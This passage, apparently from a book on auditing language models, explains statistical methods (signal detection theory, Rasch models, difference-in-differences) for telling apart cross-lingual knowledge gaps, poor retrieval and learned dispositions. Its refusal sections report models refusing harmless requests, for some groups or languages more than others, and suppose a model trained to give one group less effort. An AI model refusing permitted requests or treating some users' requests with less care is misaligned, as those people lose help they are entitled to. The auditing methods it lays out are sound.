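In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern in the last row. Their main test was ECLeKTic, a set of about 5,500 examples in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia page that exists in only one language, so the model probably learned the fact in that language, which they call the source. One question, from a Hindi page, asks when Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers 1992 in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew.

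Statisticians divide error into bias, which is a systematic deviation from the right answer, and variance, which is the spread of answers around their own average. If the model couldn't access the fact in Hebrew, we would not expect its Hebrew answers to center on the correct year, 1992. In a sample of a hundred answers per language, the Hebrew answers varied widely, but their average was close to 1992.

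In the unbiased case, switching languages flattens the model's answer probabilities without reordering them. An answer with probability p in the source language has a probability proportional to p^γ in the other language, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a 90 to 10 preference for the right answer over a wrong one becomes 75 to 25. The model is wrong more often, but taking its most common answer over repeated attempts would still tend to give the right one.

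Sampling a model several times and taking its most common answer helps when its errors are scattered (variance) but hurts when it keeps making the same error (bias). Suppose a model gives the right year 40 percent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over six wrong years. The most common of ten answers will be right about 76 percent of the time. If the other 60 percent all go to the same wrong year, that figure falls to about 27 percent, which is worse than asking once.

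Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each model and found that the average answers in the source and target languages moved closer together as they averaged more answers. They conclude that variance is the main cause of the gap. But averaging brings two sets of answers closer even when one set is biased. If every Hindi answer were 1992 and the Hebrew answers centered on 1950 with a standard deviation of 30 years, the typical distance would shrink from √(42² + 30²) ≈ 52 years for single answers to √(42² + 30²/10) ≈ 43 for averages of ten, even though the Hebrew answers would still be centered on the wrong year.

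The results on questions whose answer is a year are more convincing. Pooling raised accuracy on these questions in the other languages until, for three of four models, the remaining difference from the source language was statistically insignificant.

Piratla and colleagues also reduced the spread within a single prompt, by adding five translations of the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

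| Model | Source / other languages, usual prompt | Gap | Source / other languages, with translations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 / 49.0 | 10.9 | 57.6 / 54.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 / 58.9 | 8.8 | 66.9 / 63.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 / 36.3 | 3.8 | 39.8 / 41.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 / 58.6 | 6.0 | 65.9 / 62.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 / 30.9 | 13.4 | 51.4 / 42.9 | 8.5 |

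The source scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so GPT-5's narrower gap could be noise. Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement comes from a lower source score. But accuracy in the other languages rose for every model.

The translations may do more than reduce noise, because one of them may contain a name in a form the model recognizes. Piratla and colleagues left out translations in the source language's script to avoid revealing the name, but another script could still help. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0 models, putting the source-language names into the translated questions recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy, which looks more like a problem of access than of random error. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from a similar intervention. Starting the model's reasoning with the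 key name in its source language added 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 otherwise.

The noise explanation also has the least support for languages with the least text. ECLeKTic includes no African language, and Piratla and colleagues say their analysis may apply only to languages well represented in training. Even within their data, the translations didn't always help. For questions from Hebrew or Indonesian pages, asked in those two languages, the share that GPT-5 got right in both the source and the target language fell from 46.6 to 31.0 percent.

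### Facts that models miss in both languages

Some facts do seem to be missing. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams and professional licensing tests, in 91 languages and 86 countries, and used GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. Testing both versions shows whether a model that fails a Ghanaian question in Twi, for example, does better on the same question in English.

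A regional question is "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models scores at or below chance, 25 percent, in both languages. Of the questions about regional facts, 13.6 percent are knowledge-dark. The share is 34.2 percent for Ghana and 30.0 percent for Nigeria, each based on thousands of questions. These figures exclude questions about laws and other rules that vary by country, because a model might fail those by giving another country's answer.

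This is good evidence that ignorance is concentrated in certain places, but it doesn't show that any particular model is ignorant. If one model knows a fact and the other 22 guess, the group will average about 28 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The models also scored significantly below chance on about half of Ghana's dark questions, so they weren't simply guessing. They may share a false belief, but a bad translation or a wrong answer key could produce the same result.

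Romanou and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got right in English and wrong in the original language. Qwen 3 32B, a model with downloadable weights, lost 32.7 percent of its correct English answers this way on region-specific questions and 26.9 percent on questions whose answers don't depend on region, such as mathematics. The 5.8-point difference is the largest for any model they tested, so most of the loss appears to come from general difficulty with the language. Some of the loss is luck, since a model that guesses correctly among four options in English will guess wrong in the other language three times out of four.

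The strongest models did worse in English on region-specific questions, contrary to the usual assumption. All four commercial models tested scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language, but 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English.

### Subtracting the cost of the language

A local language can make a question harder to understand and local facts easier to recall. Suppose a model gets these scores:

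| Questions | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Local culture | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The model scores 15 points lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 5 points lower on cultural ones. If using the local language lowers both scores by the same amount, it must also give a 10-point advantage on cultural questions that partly offsets the loss: (55 − 60) − (65 − 80) = 10. This is a difference-in-differences design, which economists use to remove a background effect by measuring it where the effect of interest should be absent. From the cultural questions alone, one would conclude that English gives better access to local culture.

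*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to 79 models and 13 languages other than English. Its general questions come from Global-MMLU, a translated collection of exam questions. Its cultural questions come from regional tests, and native speakers confirmed that they require local knowledge.

The same five-point gap in accuracy can reflect a larger or smaller gap in ability depending on how hard the questions are, so Zhang and colleagues estimate abilities with a Rasch model. It sets the probability of a correct answer to 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the model's ability in a given language and on a given type of question, and b is the question's difficulty. Gaps in ability are then differences in log-odds. In the example above, the gaps are −0.77 for general questions and −0.20 for cultural ones, a relative advantage of about 0.56 on cultural questions.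 The method assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, which item-by-item tests can check.

On general questions, every model in the main comparison did worse in the local language than in English, for every language. The average gap was −0.79, roughly a fall from 80 to 64 percent. On cultural questions, models did better in the local language for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but for most other languages the gap was negative or close to zero. After subtracting the general gap from the cultural gap, the local language had an advantage in 98 percent of cases. For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, so the local languages had an advantage of 0.95 after subtraction, even though the raw cultural scores favored English.

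This advantage seems to depend more on who developed the model than on how much text is available in the language. In Chinese, it averaged 1.44 for models developed in China and 0.74 for other models, but it showed no clear trend with how well resourced a language was.

The main weakness of the design is that the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues' general questions were originally in English, and the cultural questions were in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language score in the first comparison and the English score in the second, and both errors would inflate the apparent advantage. Native speakers rated the translations of the cultural questions and the researchers removed the poor ones, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

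Guessing can also create a false advantage. Suppose a model guesses among four options when it doesn't know the answer, and switching from English to another language lowers its log-odds of knowing by the same amount on every question. If its general score falls from 80 to 65 percent, its score on a harder set will fall only from 45 to about 35 percent, because guessing keeps the score up. The Rasch model would give gaps of −0.77 and −0.43, and so an access advantage of 0.34 that doesn't exist. This matters most for weaker models, although Zhang and colleagues excluded any that scored 35 percent or less on any part of the test.

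INCLUDE-2.0 allows a cleaner check because all its questions were written in the local language and then translated into English. The table shows how many points higher the four commercial models scored in the original language than in English, calculated from Romanou and colleagues' averages. "Locally embedded" facts are those found mainly in local sources, such as details of regional cooking or folk customs.

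| Model | Not region-dependent | Widely documented regional facts | Locally embedded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |

Subtracting the first column from the last leaves an advantage of 5 to 8 points for locally embedded facts and almost none for widely documented ones. We would expect this if models recall a fact most easily in the language they read it in. Translation could still explain part of the advantage, since the name of a local dish is harder to translate than the name of a capital city. Gemini's 5.6-point lead on questions where local knowledge can't help suggests that the translations lost something, or that the model had seen some of the original exams.

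A positive result doesn't mean that the model answers cultural questions well. In the invented example, it still gets 45 percent of them wrong in the local language. The advantage also doesn't help the Swahili-speaking parent, because the right dose of a common medicine isn't a local fact, so the full drop in accuracy from asking in Swahili still applies.

### Why facts stay in one language

Nobody knows exactly how often a fact appeared in each language in an ordinary model's training data. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) controlled this by pretraining their own models on text that included 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages.

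They then estimated how much each exposure improved the model's answers in, say, English by fitting accuracy = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂, where N₁ is the number of English exposures and N₂ the number in the other language. The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much an exposure in the other language helps relative to one in English. It would be 100 percent if knowledge transferred fully between the two languages.

In a model with 360 million parameters (weights), a hundred exposures in English or Arabic were worth 0.9 exposures in the other language, averaged over both directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they were worth 5.9. For English and Russian, the figure was 1.9 in a model of the smaller size.

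Different grammar or vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because knowledge also failed to transfer between two copies of English. Gaber and colleagues gave the second copy its own set of tokens, so "bicycle" in one copy had nothing visibly in common with "bicycle" in the other. Transfer was about zero in both model sizes, but it rose to 82.7 percent when they forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation.

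They also replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised transfer from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. With a shuffled dictionary, which shared the same tokens but not their meanings, transfer was only 3.0 percent. Separate tokens therefore account for part of the barrier between real languages, but most of it remained after the replacement.

These models are far smaller than commercial assistants, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Gemini. The result that facts hardly cross between languages also fits poorly with Piratla and colleagues' finding that large models mostly reach the right answer, but with more noise. Model size may partly explain the difference, and a large model's training data may also have included the same fact in several languages.

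The experiment does establish that knowledge can become stuck in one language during pretraining, before any rater has rewarded or penalized a reply. Similarly, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds that the gap Hu and Frank described between word probabilities and explicit answers about grammar already exists in base models, so post-training can't be its only cause.

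### What would point to a disposition

Much of the gap between languages may therefore arise because the model has learned a fact but can't reliably retrieve it when the question is in a different language. For a parent who can only ask in Swahili, this is still a competence gap, but adding more medical facts to the training data may be the wrong fix if the model already has them in English.

Poor comprehension contributes too. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models answered worse in the languages tested than in English and Portuguese, even though they were given the passage containing the answer. Most often, a correct answer became a partial one. An auditor who sees a reply that gives the dose but omits the warning might blame lack of effort, although the model may have understood less.

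The evidence for a disposition is stronger when a model understands a question equally well in two languages but declines to answer more often in one of them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) provides a possible example using questions about Swiss referendums. With longer prompts, Grok refused 50 to 73 percent of the questions in French and 22 to 27 percent in German. Grok is unlikely to understand French so much worse than German. But refusals also depended heavily on the prompt. Gemini refused 98 percent of brief German questions but only 13 percent when the prompt included full context, so an auditor should vary the prompt before attributing refusals to the language.

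In medicine, refusals seem too rare to explain much of the gap between languages. *HealMed* (2026) counts them in 400 open-ended answers per language. GPT-4o refused 1.5 percent of questions in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent across all nine languages. The count includes only explicit refusals with no substantive information, so it leaves out vague replies like the one the Swahili-speaking parent received.

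Vague replies are harder to interpret. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) finds that many apparent refusals by smaller models, in languages they handle less well, are deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. Overall quality scores don't show whether the knowledge is missing either. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) finds that open-ended answers are consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, which could reflect less skill or less effort.

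To test whether the knowledge is missing, an auditor could first select dosing questions that the model answers correctly in at least 19 of 20 multiple-choice attempts in both languages. The auditor should vary the order of the options, because *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) warns that a model may prefer "no" or the second option in a particular language, regardless of the question. The auditor would then ask the same questions in open form. If the model leaves out the dose in 2 percent of English replies and 30 percent of Swahili ones, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation. The model might still struggle to write the answer in Swahili, so the auditor should also ask it to reply to the Swahili questions in English. If it still refers the parent to a clinic without stating the dose, difficulty with writing Swahili can't be the reason.

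Even then, the model may be responding to the language rather than to the people who speak it. To test this, the developer can write two English prompts that are identical except that the parent mentions speaking Swahili at home in one and French in the other. If the model omits the dose only for the Swahili speaker, it is treating the speaker differently. If it gives both parents the dose, the tendency is probably tied to Swahili text, and the developer should look for it in the Swahili practice conversations.

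## Does the model tell cases apart less well, or lean towards one answer?

Refusals are harder to judge than wrong doses, because refusing is sometimes right. An assistant should refuse someone who asks how to poison a child unnoticed, and it should answer a parent who asks how much fever medicine would be dangerous. If it refuses the parent's question more often when one group asks, it may be worse at telling that group's harmless requests from harmful ones. Or it may tell them apart as well as it does for other groups, but refuse this group on weaker evidence of harm.

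Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells cases apart separately from how much they lean towards one answer. Psychologists adapted it from radar engineering in the 1950s to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. A person who often reports hearing a tone may have good hearing, or may tend to say "yes" whether or not there was a tone.

### Two overlapping curves and a threshold

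The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, measured by a single number. Harmful requests usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but a chemistry student's blunt question may look more harmful than a poisoner's careful one. The bell curves for harmful and harmless requests therefore overlap. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and with any threshold in the overlap, it will refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

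Put zero halfway between the centers of the curves and measure distance in standard deviations. If the centers are d' apart, harmless requests center on −d'/2 and harmful ones on +d'/2. Call the threshold c. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x,

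H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

Let z undo Φ, so that z(0.90) = 1.28. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the two equations gives d', and adding them gives c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The distance d' is the sensitivity, meaning how well the model's responses distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The threshold c is the criterion, and a negative value means that the model refuses on relatively little evidence. Here is an invented audit of three groups of users:

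| Group | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 97% | 26% | 2.52 | −0.62 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The model tells B's requests apart about as well as A's, but it refuses B on less evidence. It uses the same threshold for C as for A but tells C's requests apart less well, so it makes more mistakes of both kinds.

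An audit that recorded only refusals of harmless requests would find rates of 10, 26 and 20 percent for A, B and C. This would show that B and C get worse service than A, but not why, because the false-alarm rate determines only the sum d'/2 + c. B's 26 percent could also come from a d' of 1.29 and a c of 0. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that take images, reports only refusals. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 35.4 percent of those about Black people. The gap may reflect a difference in reluctance or in how well the model recognizes an acceptable question.

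Overall accuracy is no substitute, because it depends on the mix of requests. If nine in ten test requests are harmful, the model responds correctly 95 percent of the time for B and 90 percent for A, so B seems to get the better service. If one in ten is harmful, it responds correctly 76 percent of the time for B and still 90 percent for A. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about a model that assesses damaged buildings. When a test contains many dangerous buildings, a model that is more likely to call any building dangerous will score higher, even if it is no better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

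### The decision to shoot

The best-known use of this method to study bias is the shooter task, which the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced in 2002. A participant watches a series of street scenes until a man appears holding a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. The participant has less than a second to press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot". Shooting an armed man is a hit, and shooting an unarmed man is a false alarm.

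Researchers usually find that participants set a lower criterion for Black men. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson analyzed four such experiments in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2017). In one, 108 white students shot 31 percent of the unarmed Black men and 28 percent of the unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 22 percent of the armed Black men and 24 percent of the armed White men. Applying the formulas to these averages gives almost the same d' for Black men (1.27) and White men (1.29), but a lower criterion for Black men (−0.14, compared with −0.06). On this reading, participants recognized guns equally well in both cases but needed less evidence to shoot a Black man.

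The bias also appears in groups other than American students. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) found a shooter bias against men perceived as Arab among 208 German police officers, and a similar one among 237 civilians. Earlier results for police are mixed, with some studies finding no bias or even a bias in favor of Black targets.

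Signal detection theory treats the decision as based on a single sample of evidence. Pleskac and colleagues instead fitted a diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up over a fraction of a second until it reaches a boundary for "Shoot" or one for "Don't Shoot". They used the choices and response times together to estimate where the evidence starts, how far apart the boundaries are, how fast and in which direction the evidence moves on average (the drift rate), and how much time everything else takes, such as pressing the button.

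In all four experiments, Pleskac and colleagues found no shift in the starting point toward "Shoot" when a Black man appeared. Such a shift would have indicated a predisposition to shoot. Race changed the drift rate instead. In three experiments, a gun pushed participants more strongly toward shooting when a Black man held it. In two, a harmless object pushed them less strongly toward not shooting when a Black man held it. When the researchers combined all four experiments, only the effect for guns was distinguishable from zero, and only just (estimate 0.19, 95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.39). The boundaries were also slightly further apart for Black men, which may reflect an effort to be careful.

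The same button presses can support different conclusions, depending on which model a researcher fits to them. In the experiment with the longest deadline, 850 milliseconds, a signal detection analysis showed no clear effect of race on the criterion, because the bias appeared mainly in the response times. A diffusion model analysis showed the bias in the drift rate in that experiment too.

In half the trials of another experiment, Pleskac and colleagues blurred the object, which would be expected to lower d'. Participants did miss more guns (13 percent, up from 9), but they also shot fewer unarmed men (10 percent, down from 12). A signal detection analysis therefore showed the effect as a change in the criterion, with no clear change in d'. The blur probably weakened the evidence for shooting whatever the man was holding, because a phone or wallet looks a little like a gun. That would shift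 both bell curves down while the threshold stayed in place, and the formulas can't distinguish this from a threshold that moved up.

The same ambiguity affects audits of language models. If the model rates every request from group B as slightly more suspicious, both of B's curves shift up, and the auditor will calculate the same c of −0.62 as if the threshold had dropped.

The diffusion model doesn't fully resolve this either. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have treated race itself as evidence of threat or applied a laxer standard for what counted as evidence for shooting, and that they can't tell which from their data. The estimates also depend on how researchers treat responses that miss the deadline. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, point out that many analyses ignore the deadline, although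 Pleskac and colleagues built it into their model where they needed to. It is hard to see how to apply the method to a standard language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for each token and so has no comparable response time.

### What moves a language model's criterion?

In experiments with people, changing the rewards for hits and false alarms typically shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. There would be little point in calculating both measures for language models if nothing shifted their criterion without also changing their sensitivity.

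Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. They wrote 72 prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, at three levels of detail. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. Three commercial models responded to only about 28 requests because of the cost.

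The prompts mainly moved the criterion. It averaged 0.55 when the prompt stressed answering and 0.30 when it stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. At a d' of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 percent. Adding detail to the prompts lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. But d' did differ between prompts that stressed answering (2.46) and prompts that stressed relying on evidence (2.25).

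The criterion an auditor measures therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. If a company uses different system prompts in different countries, the same model may apply a different criterion in each. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judged whether a text was AI-written. Telling a model that 80 percent of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20 percent, moved its criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either percentage.

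A model may also learn expectations like these in training. The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Assuming each kind of mistake is as bad for B as for A, B's criterion of −0.62 would be ideal if the odds that a request is harmful were e^(0.62 × 2.52) ≈ 4.8 times as high for B as for A. If most of the Swahili requests in a model's safety training happened to be harmful, the model might refuse Swahili-speaking parents on weaker evidence.

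### Reluctant to act, or unable to tell when

Models also have to decide when to act, for example by using a software tool. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how accuracy can hide the difference between two models. On an existing test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b scored 65 percent and Phi-3.5-mini 64 percent. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

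Their own test, FlipAct, has 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier when a room is very dry, or when it is dangerously wet. The model needs the same knowledge in both cases, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A rule scores each question by how much closer the tool brings the room to normal, which is 0. If the very dry room is at −2, a humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so the score is +2 and the answer is yes. If the dangerously wet room is at +3, the same humidifier takes it to +5, so the score is −2 and the answer is no. A model is more sensitive if its rate of "yes" answers rises more steeply with this score. Its criterion is the score at which that rate reaches one half.

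Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models and could estimate the criterion well for 21 of them. Of those 21, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Two versions of Mistral-Small with the same number of parameters had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10, so size alone doesn't determine the criterion.

Some of the apparent reluctance was only a tendency to answer "No". To detect this, the researchers also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. Reluctance to use the tool raises the criterion under both wordings, whereas a tendency to answer "No" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. For example, if a model's criteria are 4 and −3, its reluctance is their average, 0.5, and its tendency to answer "No" is half their difference, 3.5. Four of the 16 models tested this way showed this pattern, and the other 12 remained reluctant.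 An auditor who asks yes-or-no questions in several languages should reverse the wording in each language.

Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion by training. They pushed the internal activity of copies of four models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. Qwen3-8B's criterion fell from 2.33 to −2.11, but its accuracy rose only from 60 to 64 percent. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the four models, although the data for two of them were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and reducing both requires higher sensitivity. Training Qwen3-8B on the right answers instead more than doubled its sensitivity and raised its accuracy to 78 percent.

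A model's criterion on FlipAct did not consistently predict its criterion on four other tests, so a single test can't establish that a model is cautious in general. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Gupta and Tanwisuth varied who was asking, so their results don't show whether models apply different criteria to different groups of users, but their methods could help answer that question.

### When one curve is wider than the other

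*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing a model's temperature, and so the randomness of its word choices, moves its criterion. Three small models answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures. The two kinds of case were the model's right and wrong answers, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer.

Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also changed sensitivity. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose by 7 to 15 percentage points between the lowest and highest temperatures. This wasn't because the models knew more, since they answered fewer questions correctly, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent. The higher temperature had spread out the scores, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. It had also changed the answers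 themselves, whereas in an experiment with people, the lights or sounds stay the same when the criterion moves. A cautious system prompt lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and hardly affected the criterion (c).

Cacioli also compared Llama-3-8B before and after post-training. Sensitivity was nearly the same by one measure (1.45 and 1.39), while the criteria differed by 0.48, which fits the idea that post-training mostly changes how a model responds. But a right answer had an 84 percent chance of outscoring a wrong one before post-training and a 77 percent chance after, so sensitivity may have changed too.

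The formulas for d' and c assume the two bell curves are equally wide. To check this, researchers measure the same observer at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(FA). Equal widths produce a line with a slope of 1, and a wider curve for the cases to be detected produces a flatter line. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. The slope for human recognition memory is usually about 0.8. Cacioli's slopes describe right and wrong answers, so the difference in width may be smaller or larger for harmful and harmless requests.

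When the two curves have different widths, a shifted threshold can make the model seem worse at telling cases apart. Suppose the harmless curve has a standard deviation of 1, the harmful curve has one of 1.67, and their centers are 2.5 apart. With the threshold 1.5 above the harmless center, the model refuses 73 percent of harmful requests and 7 percent of harmless ones, and the formula gives a d' of 2.1. If the threshold for another group is one unit lower, the model refuses 88 percent of harmful requests and 31 percent of harmless ones, and d' falls to 1.7. An auditor would conclude that the model tells cases apart less well for that group, although only the threshold changed.

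Measuring each group at several thresholds is safer, for example by using system prompts that range from permissive to cautious, and plotting H against FA. If B's points fall on the same curve as A's, the groups differ only in criterion, whatever the widths. If they fall below it, the model tells cases apart less well for B. This works only if the prompts themselves don't change sensitivity much. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results support that assumption better than Cacioli's do.

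### What counts as harmful, and as a refusal?

To use the formulas, the auditor must also know which requests are harmful. If both groups send the same requests, a mislabeled one will usually distort the comparison only slightly. Comparing the requests each group sends in real life is riskier, because some requests are harder to classify. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict whether they would refuse a request and then sent them the request separately. For GPT-5.2, the d' of these predictions was 1.78 for requests it almost always answered and 0.51 for those it refused 20 to 40 percent of the time. Similarly, if one group in an audit asks more borderline questions, its d' may be lower even though the model treats identical requests identically.

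Sometimes the user's identity changes the right answer. A question about lethal doses may be routine from a nurse and worrying from someone who has just described a family quarrel. Auditors should leave such requests out, or label them separately for each user.

Auditors must also decide what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a request for clarification as a non-refusal, while Haq and Saldías count it as a "soft refusal" because the user still doesn't get the service. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, and asks for clarification on another 15 percent of each. d' is 2.49 under either definition, but c changes from 0.40 (permissive) to −0.40 (cautious) if clarifications count as refusals.

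When partial refusals are less evenly distributed, the definition of refusal can reverse a ranking. Gondil found that GPT-5.2 predicted its own behavior more accurately than Llama 3.1 405B did if partial refusals counted as refusals, at 88.9 percent versus 80.0 percent. If only full refusals counted, Llama was more accurate, at 79.7 percent versus 56.8 percent.

Grading errors can make a model look worse at telling cases apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small language model to sort replies into six types, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 replies. If a grader misclassifies one reply in ten at random, group A's rates of 90 and 10 percent become 82 and 18 percent, and its d' falls from 2.56 to 1.83. A grader that makes more mistakes in Swahili could therefore make the model seem worse at telling cases apart in Swahili than it is.

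Counting every reply without harmful help as a hit causes the opposite error, because a model that can't write a coherent reply in Hindi would be scored as having recognized a harmful request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, only 40 percent of 200 replies without harmful help from smaller models in Chinese and Hindi were genuine refusals, and most of the rest were deflections or failed answers.

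### Rates near 0 and 100 percent

A model that refuses every harmful request has no finite d', because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal to the counts, so that H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1), and FA is corrected the same way. The d' of a perfect model then depends on the number of requests in the test. A model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests gets a d' of 3.57, and with ten times as many requests it gets 5.31.

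The estimates of d' for the commercial models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested are 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. Pooling the answers under several prompts makes values above 3.57 possible, but the answers still concern the same few requests, which is too little evidence to rank the three models.

When a refusal rate is near zero, a few replies can change d' substantially, even in a large test. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in languages with little training text, while still answering harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in English and 60 percent in Swahili, and refuses 5 of 250 harmless requests in English. If it also refuses 5 of 250 in Swahili, d' falls from 3.34 to 2.31. If it refuses only 1, d' falls to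 2.91, and more of the change comes from a shift in criterion. Those four replies account for more than half of the apparent loss of sensitivity, so an auditor should use many harmless requests, including some that are difficult for the model.

### Why c is not simply disposition

A learned disposition can lower d' without changing c, so a lower d' does not always mean less competence. Suppose training has taught a model to put less effort into requests from group D. It ignores the content of 40 percent of them and refuses half of those at random, and it handles the rest exactly as it handles A's. It then refuses 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 percent of D's harmful requests and 26 percent of the harmless ones. That gives a d' of 1.29 and a c of 0, as if the model were only worse at telling D's requests apart, although it could tell them apart as well as A's.

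A low d' is therefore better evidence of missing competence when D's requests are in Swahili than when they differ from A's only in a line about the user's schooling.

Incompetence can also shift the criterion, c, as blurring did in the shooter task. A model that picks up fewer signs of danger in Swahili will rate both harmful and harmless requests as safer. Its criterion will look more permissive, although it never learned in training to be lenient with Swahili speakers.

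A high d' is still good evidence of competence, since a model can't consistently separate requests it has no way to tell apart, but a low d' is weaker evidence that the competence is missing. Probes may show whether the model's internal states distinguish the requests even when its replies do not. Process dissociation is meant to separate the influence of a stereotype from the influence of the evidence.

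## Can a stereotype's pull be separated from the use of evidence?

Suppose a text states that a woman repaired an office's server while a man watched. Asked who repaired it, a language model answers "the man". The model has failed to use the evidence, but that alone doesn't explain why it chose the man. If it names the woman just as often when the text says a man did the repair, its errors come only from failing to use the evidence. If it mostly errs by naming the man, a stereotype is probably determining its answer when it fails to use the evidence.

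Process dissociation, a method from memory research, estimates the stereotype's pull and the use of evidence separately. It compares cases where the evidence and the stereotype point to the same answer with cases where they point to different ones.

### Famous names, guns and tools

The psychologist Larry Jacoby wanted to separate deliberate remembering from a vague sense of familiarity. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes an experiment in which participants read 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then learned that none belonged to famous people. Later they judged whether names were famous. Participants who had monitored a stream of digits while reading the list were more likely to call a name from the list famous than a new one, while those who had given the list their full attention were less likely to. Familiarity made a listed name seem famous, but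 remembering that it was on the list ruled this out, so mistakenly calling it famous showed the influence of familiarity.

This design understates familiarity, because remembering hides some of its effect. In 1991 Jacoby added a condition in which remembering and familiarity favor the same answer, which let him calculate the size of each influence.

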